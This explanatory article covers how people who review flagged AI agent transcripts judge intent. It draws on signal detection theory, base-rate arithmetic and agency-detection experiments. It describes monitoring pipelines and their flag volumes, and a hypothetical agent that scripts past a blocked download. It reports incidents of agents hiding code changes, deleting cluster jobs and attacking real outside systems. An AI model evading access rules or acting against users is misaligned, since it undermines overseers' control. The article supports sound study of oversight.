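# How people who monitor AI systems read intent into ambiguous signals

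## What AI monitoring staff see and what it means to over-read agency

Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands, editing files and calling other software) keep records of what the agents do, and some of their staff check these records for signs of trouble. Much of this work is interpretation. If an agent deletes a folder nobody asked it to delete, for example, staff have to decide whether it did so for a purpose, misread an instruction, or acted close to randomly. Agency here means the capacity to act towards a goal. Intent is narrower and means choosing a particular act for a particular end. Over-reading agency means judging a goal or intent to be more likely than the evidence and the base rate support. The base rate is the share of all such cases in which the goal or intent is real.

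Dismissing every suspicious action as a glitch is as serious a mistake as reading bad intent into every error message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published test cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript against a user's instructions.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour against some benchmark. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to halting a process or escalating a decision. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight, where people can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where people look for trends and redesign the system. Staff who review AI agents fall somewhere between the two, because they judge single runs but often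 after the run has ended.

### From an agent's action to a human judgement

In a hypothetical run, a coding agent is assigned to repair a software build that keeps failing. It runs a standard command to download a package it needs, but a company rule blocks the command and the agent gets an error. The agent then runs a short script that requests the same package from the same address. The script works, the build passes, and the agent reports that the build is fixed.

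The run's telemetry consists of actions, tool calls, text, error counts, resource use, and any scores that other software computes from these. The transcript is the full record of what the system read, wrote, and did. It usually includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

People read very few transcripts. A monitor, usually another AI model, first scores the transcripts and flags any that look possibly harmful or misaligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such arrangement in detail, with two monitors that both run on Claude Opus 4.6. One sees only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also sees the prompts, and the transcripts it covers include everything the first one flagged. In the invented run, the first monitor would score the script that downloads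 a package without seeing the user's request or the error that preceded it, both of which the second would see.

The monitor without prompts flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered. The monitor with prompts flagged 0.3% in an early version, and 1% once Anthropic had it reason in writing before giving a score. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the flags from the monitor with prompts. A summarising tool condenses the rest into about 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher. Across both monitors, staff read on the order of 50 transcripts a week by hand. So a reviewer may well first see the retried download as a few lines that one model wrote about a transcript that another model scored.

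If the reviewer finds the behaviour strange, the case goes to an internal message channel, where staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic is more likely to assign staff to a major problem it has observed than to a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. After an investigation, the company may reverse the action, search for similar ones, patch security or change how it trains the next model.

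The volumes grew during the year. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. In November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, used Anthropic's later disclosures to estimate that roughly 100,000 transcripts were flagged each week. People still read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the April filter still removed 95% of flags, about 5,000 a week would remain, a hundred times as many as people read, so the ranking and summarising steps largely determine which runs a human judges.

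Those 100,000 flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. April's 1.2% comes from a different set of traffic and a single monitor, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that the agents behave better now.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's March 2026 reporting that between one and ten in every 100,000 internal coding trajectories went to human review. The speed of review also varies widely. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the run. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

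Outside customers see less. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers who build on its models, describes an alert that contains only an identification number. The developer uses the number to look up a category of concern, sometimes given without a reason, and then has to find the affected work in their own records and compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. According to the page, a flag means that the actions need review, and that nobody has yet established that the agent went against its instructions.

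### Four claims about the same record

A reviewer who sees the retried download might make at least four claims about it, each requiring evidence that the previous one did not.

1. Something unusual happened.
2. The behaviour served a goal.
3. The agent intended the act.
4. The intent was concealed or hostile.

"Unusual" is a comparison, so the evidence for the first claim lies mostly outside the transcript. How often do agents on similar jobs answer a blocked download by writing a script? If a third of them do, the retry is ordinary, however striking it looks to someone who has never seen one. (Ordinary is not the same as acceptable. The company may still want it to stop.)

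Suppose it turns out to be rare. It could still be noise. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same task can act differently on two occasions, and one odd action may be a draw that hardly ever comes up. The remedy is to run the task again, many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this on science and general-knowledge questions, coding jobs and safety questions, mostly with at least 30 samples of each, and split the models' errors into two parts:

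error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the scatter of the runs around the model's own average. Error-incoherence is the share of variance in the total error. It ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, it rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This matters to reviewers because agent runs are often long. The models tested are all well behind today's, so the exact amounts may not carry over.

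If the agent writes the script in 28 of 30 reruns, that rules out noise, but it doesn't show that the agent has a goal, because stable behaviour can have a mundane cause. Perhaps most failed downloads in the agent's training came from unreliable networks, where trying another tool was sensible. Perhaps the error message never mentioned a rule, in which case rewriting the message could fix the problem, though it would do nothing about a one-off random result. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent failure as the mark of a misaligned system. That is reasonable for sorting large numbers of errors, but a model that misreads a term the same way 30 times is also consistent. An agent could also do something in only one of 30 runs and still do it on purpose that time.

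An AI system can do damage without intending to. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The company calls the deletions both inadvertent and a clear violation of what the user wanted.

The useful evidence for the second claim, that the behaviour served a goal, is whether the agent works around obstacles and stops when the goal is met. A thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), measures this by comparing the probability that the agent's way of acting reaches a given outcome with the highest probability that any way of acting could achieve. When the two are close, the agent has behaved much as something pursuing that outcome would. A random agent might do so by luck, so the thesis adds a second quantity, the scope of agency, to measure confidence in the assessment. The thesis describes the result as evidence of "intentional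 behaviour", but the comparison uses only actions and outcomes, so it supports the second claim but not the third, and doesn't show what the agent understood.

The reviewer of the retried download could apply the same idea by rerunning the task with the package already installed. If the agent no longer writes the script, the download was for the sake of the build, but if it still does, the script looks more like habit. Repairing the build explains everything in the record so far. A reviewer who suspects another goal, such as gaining network access for its own sake, would need to see behaviour that the assigned job can't explain, for example further connection attempts after the build had passed.

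The third claim is true only if the agent understood the error as a prohibition and chose the script to get past it. People who write instructions for automated graders have had to make this requirement explicit. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a grader judges test scenarios in which an AI system can use an override code that stops a rescue. The grader counts the answer as harmful only if the system understood what the code would do and used it anyway. If the system thought the code would confirm the rescue, its answer counts as a tragic mistake. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, uses the chain of thought to separate harms the agent intended from those it caused by accident while pursuing a harmless goal.

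The record often doesn't show whether an AI system acted deliberately. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects reports of AI misbehaviour from public sources, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files. The agent might be pursuing its own objective, or it might have misunderstood or lost track of what the user asked for. The researchers told their classifier to default to mundane error when uncertain. That is a sensible way to keep a count conservative, but a case classified as an error may still have a 40% chance of being deliberate. The researchers also expect mundane error to become a less plausible explanation as models get better at following complicated instructions.

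The model's chain of thought could help explain the download. "The network seems unreliable" would suggest an innocent explanation, while "the rule covers this tool but perhaps not a script" would suggest that the model was looking for a way around the rule. Neither would be conclusive, as Anthropic found with its own models. In July 2026, it disclosed incidents in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

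For the reassessment, Anthropic reread the reasoning, asked the model follow-up questions at points partway through the transcript, examined the model's internal activity, and edited the transcripts and had the model continue from there. The last method gave the clearest result. At one decision point, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Rereading the original text could not have measured this gap between what the model wrote about its situation and what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet brought that route of attack down to zero.

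A reviewer could make the same edit to the invented run by changing the error message so that it plainly forbids the download, then checking whether the script still appears. If it doesn't, the original retry was probably a misunderstanding. If it does, an explicit prohibition doesn't deter the agent, and the third claim becomes much more likely, though the reviewer still has to ask whether the agent also read the original error as a prohibition.

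The fourth claim also requires either an effort to keep people from finding out or a goal opposed to what they want. One can occur without the other, since an agent might hide a workaround that it used for a loyal purpose. In the invented run, the agent mentions only in its final report that the build is fixed. Leaving out the workaround is weak evidence of concealment, because reports leave most things out. The evidence would be stronger if the agent routinely listed its other workarounds and omitted only this one, wrote that the first command had succeeded, or deleted the log of the block. In the September assessment, Anthropic judged the conduct reckless and the reasoning biased, but found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

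"Misaligned", the word staff use most, doesn't correspond to any one of the four claims. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the definition from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A computation in the model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude, and if it could plausibly influence the output. The definition excludes honest mistakes but includes recklessness, even without hostile intent. A reviewer can therefore correctly call a run misaligned even if the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

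### Over-reading as excess probability

A judgement about intent is best stated as a probability. Over-reading is then the amount by which that probability exceeds what the evidence and the base rate support. For example, suppose 20 out of 1,000 flagged retries are knowing attempts to get past a rule, and the phrase "get around this" appears in the chain of thought in 60% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980. The phrase then appears in 12 knowing cases and 98 innocent ones, so the probability of intent, given only the phrase, is 12 in 110, or about 11%. A reviewer who estimates 60% from the phrase has over-read by about 49 percentage points, and one who estimates 1% has under-read by about 10.

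A reviewer can put the probability of intent at 11% and still be right to escalate the case, because that decision also depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Signal detection theory separates this willingness to say yes from the ability to tell cases apart. If the investigation finds a confusing error message, the reviewer has not over-read the agent's behavior by escalating. It would have been a mistake, though, to write "the agent deliberately evaded the network rule" at the top of the ticket.

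The definition applies to each claim on the ladder separately, with one constraint. An intended act serves some goal, and concealed or hostile intent is still intent, so the probability can stay level or fall from the second claim to the fourth but can never rise. A reviewer who thinks it 30% likely that the agent understood the block, and 50% likely that it was covering its tracks, has made an error that is visible without any investigation. (The first claim sits outside this ordering, since plenty of goal-directed behaviour is completely usual.)

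Other errors are harder to see. A reviewer who puts the chance of intent at 60% and turns out to be wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, since four in ten such judgements should be wrong. Telling over-reading from bad luck requires many judgements on cases with known answers, and no AI company has published such a test of the people who read its flags.

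## Signal detection theory and why a false alarm is not always a mistake

Suppose a company did run such a test. It gives a reviewer 1,000 flagged transcripts, 20 of which contain real intent, in the sense that the agent understood a rule and chose to get past it. The reviewer answers yes or no to each. A yes to one of the 20 is a hit, and a no is a miss. A yes to one of the other 980 is a false alarm, and a no is a correct rejection. (The numbers for this reviewer are invented throughout.)

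The hit rate, H, is the share of real cases in which the reviewer says yes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of innocent cases in which the reviewer says yes. The miss and correct-rejection rates follow from these, since a reviewer who catches 84% of the real cases must miss 16%.

A hit rate alone does not show how well someone can tell a signal from its absence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says they recognize every one. The person could have an excellent memory, or could be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects every agent would get a perfect score on a test made up only of misbehaving agents.

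### Two overlapping distributions

The theory assumes that the evidence a reviewer gets from each transcript can be placed on a single scale from innocent-looking to suspicious. Most innocent transcripts look dull, but a few contain a phrase like "get around this" for harmless reasons. Some real cases also look dull. In the simplest version, each group forms a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide, but the one for real cases is centered higher on the scale. Where the curves overlap, an innocent transcript and a real case can look equally suspicious.

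The reviewer's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the example d′ is 2, so if the average innocent transcript scores 0, the average real case scores 2. The reviewer also needs a criterion, the score above which they answer yes. If the criterion is 1, halfway between the averages, the reviewer answers yes to 84% of real cases and 16% of innocent ones.

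Nobody can observe the curves directly, so researchers work backwards from the answers. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1 − (−1) = 2

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = −[1 + (−1)]/2 = 0

The second quantity, c, is the criterion measured from the midpoint. It is negative for a reviewer who says yes readily and positive for one who demands a lot of evidence. (On the example's scale, which starts at the average innocent transcript, the criterion is always c plus 1.)

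Wixted compares two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their memory is equally good, with a d′ of 2 for both, but the second person says yes more readily, with c at −1. As a result, the second gets only 74% of the answers right, while the first gets 84%. Percentage correct is even more misleading when real cases are rare. A reviewer who said no to all 1,000 transcripts would miss every real case and still be right 98% of the time.

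As the reviewer lowers the criterion, hits and false alarms both rise. Plotting H against F for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the reviewer never says yes, to the top right, where the reviewer always does. When d′ is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal, and it bows further towards the top left corner as d′ rises. Telling reviewers to be more careful, or more vigilant, mostly moves them along the curve they are already on. To reach a higher curve, they need more skill or better evidence, such as the user's original request.

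The area under the curve summarizes performance across all criteria. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. That probability is 50% for a reviewer with no sensitivity and 92% when d′ is 2.

### Setting the criterion

A criterion can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more often real cases produce evidence of exactly that strength than innocent cases do. At the midpoint, where the curves cross, β is 1. The formula ln β = c × d′ links the two measures. Locke and Robinson (2021) use it in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* to compare people whose sensitivity differs.

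The best β depends on how common real cases are and what each error costs. If correct answers cost nothing, and p is the base rate:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In the example, the first bracket is 980/20, or 49. If the two errors are equally bad, the reviewer should say yes only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely in a real case as in any other, which puts the criterion at about 2.95. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the two brackets cancel out and the best criterion is the midpoint.

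| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are correct | Best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 20 | 490 | 4% | 362 times a false alarm |
| 1 (midpoint) | 84% | 16% | 17 | 157 | 10% | 49 times |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 6 | 6 | 50% | 2.4 times |
| 2.95 | 17% | 0.16% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 69% | the same |

The positive predictive value is the share of reports that are correct. It equals pH / [pH + (1 − p)F], where p is the base rate, H is the reviewer's hit rate and F is the reviewer's false-alarm rate, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer.

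The midpoint reviewer looks careless, with 157 innocent agents reported for the sake of 17 guilty ones. But let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss 49. The midpoint reviewer's false alarms then cost 157 units, and the three or so misses cost about the same again, for a total of around 314. The reviewer at 2.95, most of whose reports are correct, misses nearly 17 real cases and runs up a bill of about 814. (Reporting every transcript would cost 980, and so would reporting none.)

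A ratio of 49 isn't extreme. If checking a false alarm takes an engineer one hour, a miss would have to create 49 hours of work, a bit more than a normal week. An agent that knowingly gets around access rules could easily do more damage than that. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the best possible reviewer would make about 18 errors, and someone who ignored every flag would make 20. At that base rate and sensitivity, reading the transcripts would hardly be worth the effort.

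The same rule can be written as a probability. A reviewer should report any transcript whose chance of containing intent is higher than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 1/50, or 2%, when a miss costs 49 times as much. So the right response to a transcript exactly at the midpoint is to report it and to write down "2%". Taken together, everything above the midpoint averages about 10%.

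Signal detection theory offers two ways to detect over-reading, which a count of false alarms can't reveal. The first is to compare the probability a reviewer states with the probability the evidence supports. A typical report from the midpoint reviewer warrants about 10%, so stating 60% would be over-reading. The second is to check the reviewer's criterion against the harm each kind of error does. If a miss does only 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion is 2.5, and a reviewer who stays at the midpoint causes about four times as much harm as necessary. Without an estimate of these harms, there is no basis for calling a criterion too loose or too strict.

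Locke and Robinson note that people usually shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In an experiment they reanalyse, people had to tell high tones from low ones, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". The best c was about −0.4. Healthy volunteers averaged −0.13, a third of the way there, and people with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, slightly on the wrong side of zero. If a reviewer looking for rare cases, with both kinds of error equally bad, also moved only a third of the way from the midpoint to the best criterion, they would make about 13 correct reports and 48 false ones, compared with 3 and 2 at the best criterion. That would look like a tendency to see intent everywhere, though it might only be a failure to adjust enough for rarity. The extrapolation is loose, because the tone experiment varied rewards, not rarity, and criteria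 can also drift as real cases become scarcer.

### Error management theory and biased beliefs

Evolutionary psychologists have used the same mathematics to develop error management theory, which holds that natural selection made people more prone to some errors of judgement than to others. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, argue that some biases shouldn't count as flaws. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, argue that if one kind of error repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than the other, selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. A smoke detector works on this principle. It goes off for burnt toast because one that never did would also miss some fires.

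Haselton and Nettle's main example is a walker who sees something long and thin in the grass. Suppose there are nine sticks for every snake, and that ignoring a snake is 50 times as bad as stepping back from a stick. Then β is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, and the walker should step back even if the evidence is five times more typical of sticks than of snakes. They describe this as a case where a stick is over five times more likely than a snake, but that leaves out the nine sticks per snake. With those included, the odds are 50 to 1 against a snake, and stepping back is still correct.

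*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) describes one application of signal detection theory, the hypothesis that people have an overactive detector for agents. A rustle in a dark forest is usually nothing, but missing an attacker is worse than wasting a little energy on a false alarm.

The theory can't determine which way a judgement should lean until someone has worked out the costs of each kind of error. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) uses the theory to explain why people credit others with understanding them, but openly assumes that the costs favour doing so. Anyone who says that people who review AI systems are "naturally" biased towards seeing intent is making a similar assumption. A reviewer who has to justify every escalation to a busy engineering team may well find false alarms worse than misses.

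A more basic objection is that cautious behaviour doesn't require distorted beliefs. The walker can step back while knowing that the object is almost certainly a stick. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, illustrate this with an imaginary George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose 2% of women would welcome an approach, Clooney knows this exactly, and missing an opportunity is so bad for him that a 1% chance is enough to justify an approach. He approaches every woman and gets slapped 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate.

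If a miss is z times as bad as a false alarm, someone who always takes the option with the better expected outcome will act once they think the probability of a real problem is at least 1/(1 + z). That threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 20% when a miss is 4 times as bad, and 2% when it is 49 times as bad. Most of the drop happens at low ratios, so even a mild difference between the errors can produce behaviour that looks strange to an outsider.

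McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." By that definition, a reviewer who escalates a transcript believes in the agent's intent, whatever probability the reviewer wrote on the ticket. This removes the distinction between what reviewers believe and how they act, which a company needs if it wants to know whether its staff are reading too much intent into transcripts.

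They don't reject the theory but think it needs another assumption. All else equal, accurate beliefs combined with a cautious decision rule beat inaccurate beliefs. A person who correctly estimates when an approaching object will arrive, and gets ready early, does better than one who misjudges the arrival time. Selection would favour distorted beliefs only if something prevented accurate ones, for example if the brain circuitry for them took too many resources. That is possible, but someone would have to show it for each kind of judgement.

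Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) later tried to separate the two explanations in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, using a model and a matching experiment. When one error had worse consequences than the other, people made the less serious error more often. A prime meant to activate a bias towards detecting agents had no detectable effect on their choices. That supports the plainer explanation, though a null result from one prime can't rule out the other. In the model, too, beliefs often move towards the truth as evidence comes in, unless a cognitive bias is strong.

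A negative c doesn't show that a reviewer has decided to be cautious, because a change in perception can also shift c. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging whether lines were long or short, with arrowheads that make a line look longer or shorter than it is (the Müller-Lyer illusion). The simulated people's criterion stayed the same and only the perceived lengths changed, but the effect appeared in c and not in d′.

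Two very different reviewers of the 1,000 transcripts can therefore produce the same results. One sees the evidence accurately and lowers the criterion from 1 to 0 because misses are harmful. The other keeps the criterion at 1, but every transcript looks one standard deviation more suspicious than it should. Both have 98% hits, 50% false alarms and a c of −1, although the second is over-reading and the first might not be. Asking both for probabilities would help to tell them apart. So would raising the penalty for false alarms, since a reviewer who is deliberately cautious should then flag fewer transcripts.

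False alarms can also depend on how closely an innocent case resembles a real one. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020), 48 people moved a hand in circles while watching a dot on a screen. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. People said they were in control on 88% of the trials where they were, and on 36% of those where they weren't. They were more likely to claim control on a replayed trial when the dot happened to move much like their hand. A model using only that resemblance accounted for about two-thirds of the differences between people in how readily they claimed control. Such errors are usually attributed to an inflated belief in one's own influence, but adding a general tendency to say "yes" didn't significantly improve the model.

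The result explains only part of the leaning, since data simulated from people's sensitivity to the resemblance showed a weaker leaning than the real answers did. It also concerns people's judgements about themselves. Still, a company could test whether the contents of each transcript are enough to predict its reviewers' answers, or whether the prediction also has to include a general suspicion of AI systems. If the transcripts are enough, many of the false alarms are reasonable responses to misleading evidence, and training reviewers to be less suspicious would also make them miss more real cases.

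### Why most alarms about rare events are false

So far the base rate has been 2%, but it can be far lower for computer break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how that affects a detection system. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick.

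Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are relevant. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are correct, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

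When intrusions are rare, cutting false alarms raises the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) much more than catching more intrusions does. With 70% detection, cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to one in a million, would raise it from 58% to 93%. Axelsson concluded that designers should judge a false-alarm rate against the number of real intrusions they expect, rather than the total amount of traffic. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high by this standard, though some that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it. Those systems are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor that scores AI transcripts. If one transcript in 100,000 contained real intent, and a monitor caught all of them while flagging one innocent transcript in 1,000, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

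That 1% then becomes the base rate for the human reviewer. The 2% in the worked example is likewise the positive predictive value of whatever flagged the 1,000 transcripts. A monitor with a poor positive predictive value can still be useful, since here it raises the share of real cases from one in 100,000 to one in 100. But it also removes the obviously innocent transcripts, and the innocent ones that remain are harder to tell from real cases, so a reviewer's d′ will usually be lower on flagged transcripts than on a random sample.

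One way to handle this dilemma is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. In the 1,000-transcript example, one yes from the midpoint reviewer raises the probability of intent from 2% to about 10%. A second yes based on independent evidence would raise it to 36%, and a third to 75%. Independent evidence is hard to get, though. Three people who read the same misleading sentence will tend to make the same mistake, so the extra evidence should come from somewhere else, such as the agent's later runs. Waiting is also a poor policy if the agent could do serious harm in the meantime.

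### Where the model strains

Standard signal detection theory has two states of the world, signal and noise, but intent can fall between them. An agent may half-register a rule, or treat it as probably not applying. Fuzzy signal detection theory allows for such cases, and *Driver's Personality and Behavior for Boosting Automobile Security and Sensing Health Problems* (2021) applies it to motorists in Mexico City. Under the fuzzy theory, a transcript can be 0.5 intentional, and a reviewer who rates it 0.8 scores 0.5 of a hit, 0.3 of a false alarm and 0.2 of a correct rejection. However, reviewers can confuse "half intentional" with "a 50% chance of being fully intentional", because both can be recorded as the same number. Axelsson raises the related problem that a single hit rate averages over many kinds of intrusion, some much harder to detect than others.

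The chance of a false alarm also depends on how much activity is judged as a unit. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event, and acknowledged that this avoided the question of how much data a detector must see before we can say it missed something. Agent runs differ enormously in length, so a long-running agent could look far more suspicious than a short-running one only because it did more. If a monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on each action, a run of 500 innocent actions has a 39% chance of setting off at least one.

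The assumption of equally wide curves may fail too. Real cases could range from blatant to nearly invisible, which would make their curve wider than the curve for innocent cases. Then d′ changes with the criterion, and a reviewer can seem to gain or lose skill just by becoming stricter. Wixted recommends the area under the ROC curve as the more robust measure for practical purposes. To plot that curve, a company needs graded answers from its reviewers, such as confidence ratings, because yes-or-no answers give only one point on it.

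The hardest problem is that every formula here requires knowing which cases were real. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. Reviewers can often check later whether an output was accurate, but whether it was unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Judging intent is more like judging fairness. Flagging a reckless agent with no hostile aim is correct under Anthropic's definition of "misaligned" but might be a false alarm under a definition that requires knowing evasion, so the same reviewer could get different scores on the same transcripts.

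Even a very good answer key can distort the results when real cases are rare. Suppose the people who prepare the 1,000 transcripts correctly label all 20 real cases but wrongly label 2% of the innocent ones as intentional. About 20 innocent transcripts then join the 20 real cases, so about half of the transcripts labeled intentional are innocent. The midpoint reviewer's real ability is unchanged, but if the labeling mistakes are random, the measured hit rate falls from 84% to 50% and the measured d′ from 2 to about 1. If the mistakes all fall on transcripts that also fooled the reviewer, which is likely when the labelers and the reviewer relied on the same suspicious phrases, the measured d′ rises to about 2.5.

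## Experiments on whether people have an overactive agency detector

Wrong labels are less of a worry in a laboratory because the experimenter decides which displays contain an agent. Psychologists have used this control to test the popular idea that people see agents that aren't there because they have an inborn agent detector that goes off too easily.

The idea comes from research on religion. In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that belief in gods grows out of a habit of mistaking other things for people. Guthrie later wrote that "perception is betting", meaning that when people can't tell what something is, they bet on the possibility that would matter most, such as a burglar rather than the wind. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive agency detection device, or HADD. Barrett described it as a specialised part of the mind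 that becomes more active when people feel they might be prey or are looking for prey. Both writers rely on the reasoning behind error management theory.

*Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2017) argues that Barrett never specified how the device works, so it is hard to predict exactly when it should go wrong. Researchers have still drawn some predictions from Barrett's account. When a display is unclear, people should lean towards saying that an agent is present, which means a negative c. This lean should grow as the display gets harder to make out and when people feel threatened.

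### Looking for agents under threat

The usual test uses a point-light walker, a film of 12 white dots that mark the joints of a walking person. Most people immediately see someone walking, even without an outline. In half of the films, the experimenter scrambles the positions of the dots but keeps each dot's movement, so there is no walker. Extra moving dots add visual noise. The viewer watches for two seconds and then says whether there was a walker.

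Maij and colleagues used this task in four of their six experiments, which had 233 participants in all. They tried to frighten people with pictures of snakes and guns, or with dissonant orchestral music like that in horror films. In another experiment, people toured a dark virtual basement and listened for voices in white noise. Threat didn't increase false detections in any of these experiments. In all five experiments with walkers or voices, c was generally positive, meaning that participants were readier to say nobody was there, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Adding more dots made the walkers harder to detect but didn't significantly change c.

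The finding about threat is less certain than the one about the general bias. In one experiment, participants found the pictures of snakes and guns no more frightening than those of dirty toilets and cockroaches. The music was better at raising anxiety, which rose from 1.9 to 2.6 on a five-point scale in one group, but it was unrelated to the walkers. Most of the experiments also had only about 30 participants, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

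Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, tested whether people make more false detections when the agents themselves are the threat. Participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and were asked to press a button whenever they detected one of the "beings" said to live there. One group was told the beings were hostile, the other that they were neutral. The forest was empty. Among the 199 people in the final sample, the hostile-beings group averaged 4.9 false detections and the neutral-beings group 3.1. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060).

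That isn't good evidence that threat has no effect, because the researchers' equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, couldn't rule out a meaningful one. Across the whole sample, more anxious people pressed the button more often (r = 0.24). Fear could have a modest effect, but the correlation could also arise because people who thought they weren't alone became anxious.

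About 65% of participants pressed the button at least once. The researchers had told them that the forest was inhabited, so anyone who believed this and heard a branch crack had a decent reason to press, even without an overactive detector. Some later realised that they had been hearing their own virtual footsteps. Because the forest contained no real agents, there were no hits or misses, so nobody can calculate d′ or c.

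### When the question is about intent

One of Maij and colleagues' experiments is closer to what AI reviewers do, because participants had to judge intent. The 37 participants watched six-second clips of moving geometric shapes and judged whether the shapes were moving intentionally. They said yes to 96% of the clips in which the shapes pursued goals, 10% of those in which the shapes bounced around mechanically, and 55% of those in which the shapes moved at random.

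Overall, these participants leaned slightly towards seeing intent. That fits Anders Lisdorf's suggestion that people over-detect intentions rather than agents. However, this bias was close to zero, and the movement in the random clips wasn't entirely random. The shapes never touched, so viewers may have thought they were dodging one another.

Horror music didn't make people report intent more often, but it did make them worse at telling intentional clips from the rest. It also made them rate the movements in the intentional clips as more negative, at 7.0 compared with 6.6 for neutral music on a scale from 1 (positive) to 9 (negative). Similarly, in the virtual forest, people who expected hostile beings described predatory animals and a long-limbed humanoid, while some of the others imagined fairies or shy, harmless creatures. Those descriptions came from a questionnaire after the task, so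 they may reflect what people had heard about the beings more than what they perceived. Still, fear seems to affect what kind of agent people imagine at least as much as it affects whether they report one.

### Believers and sceptics

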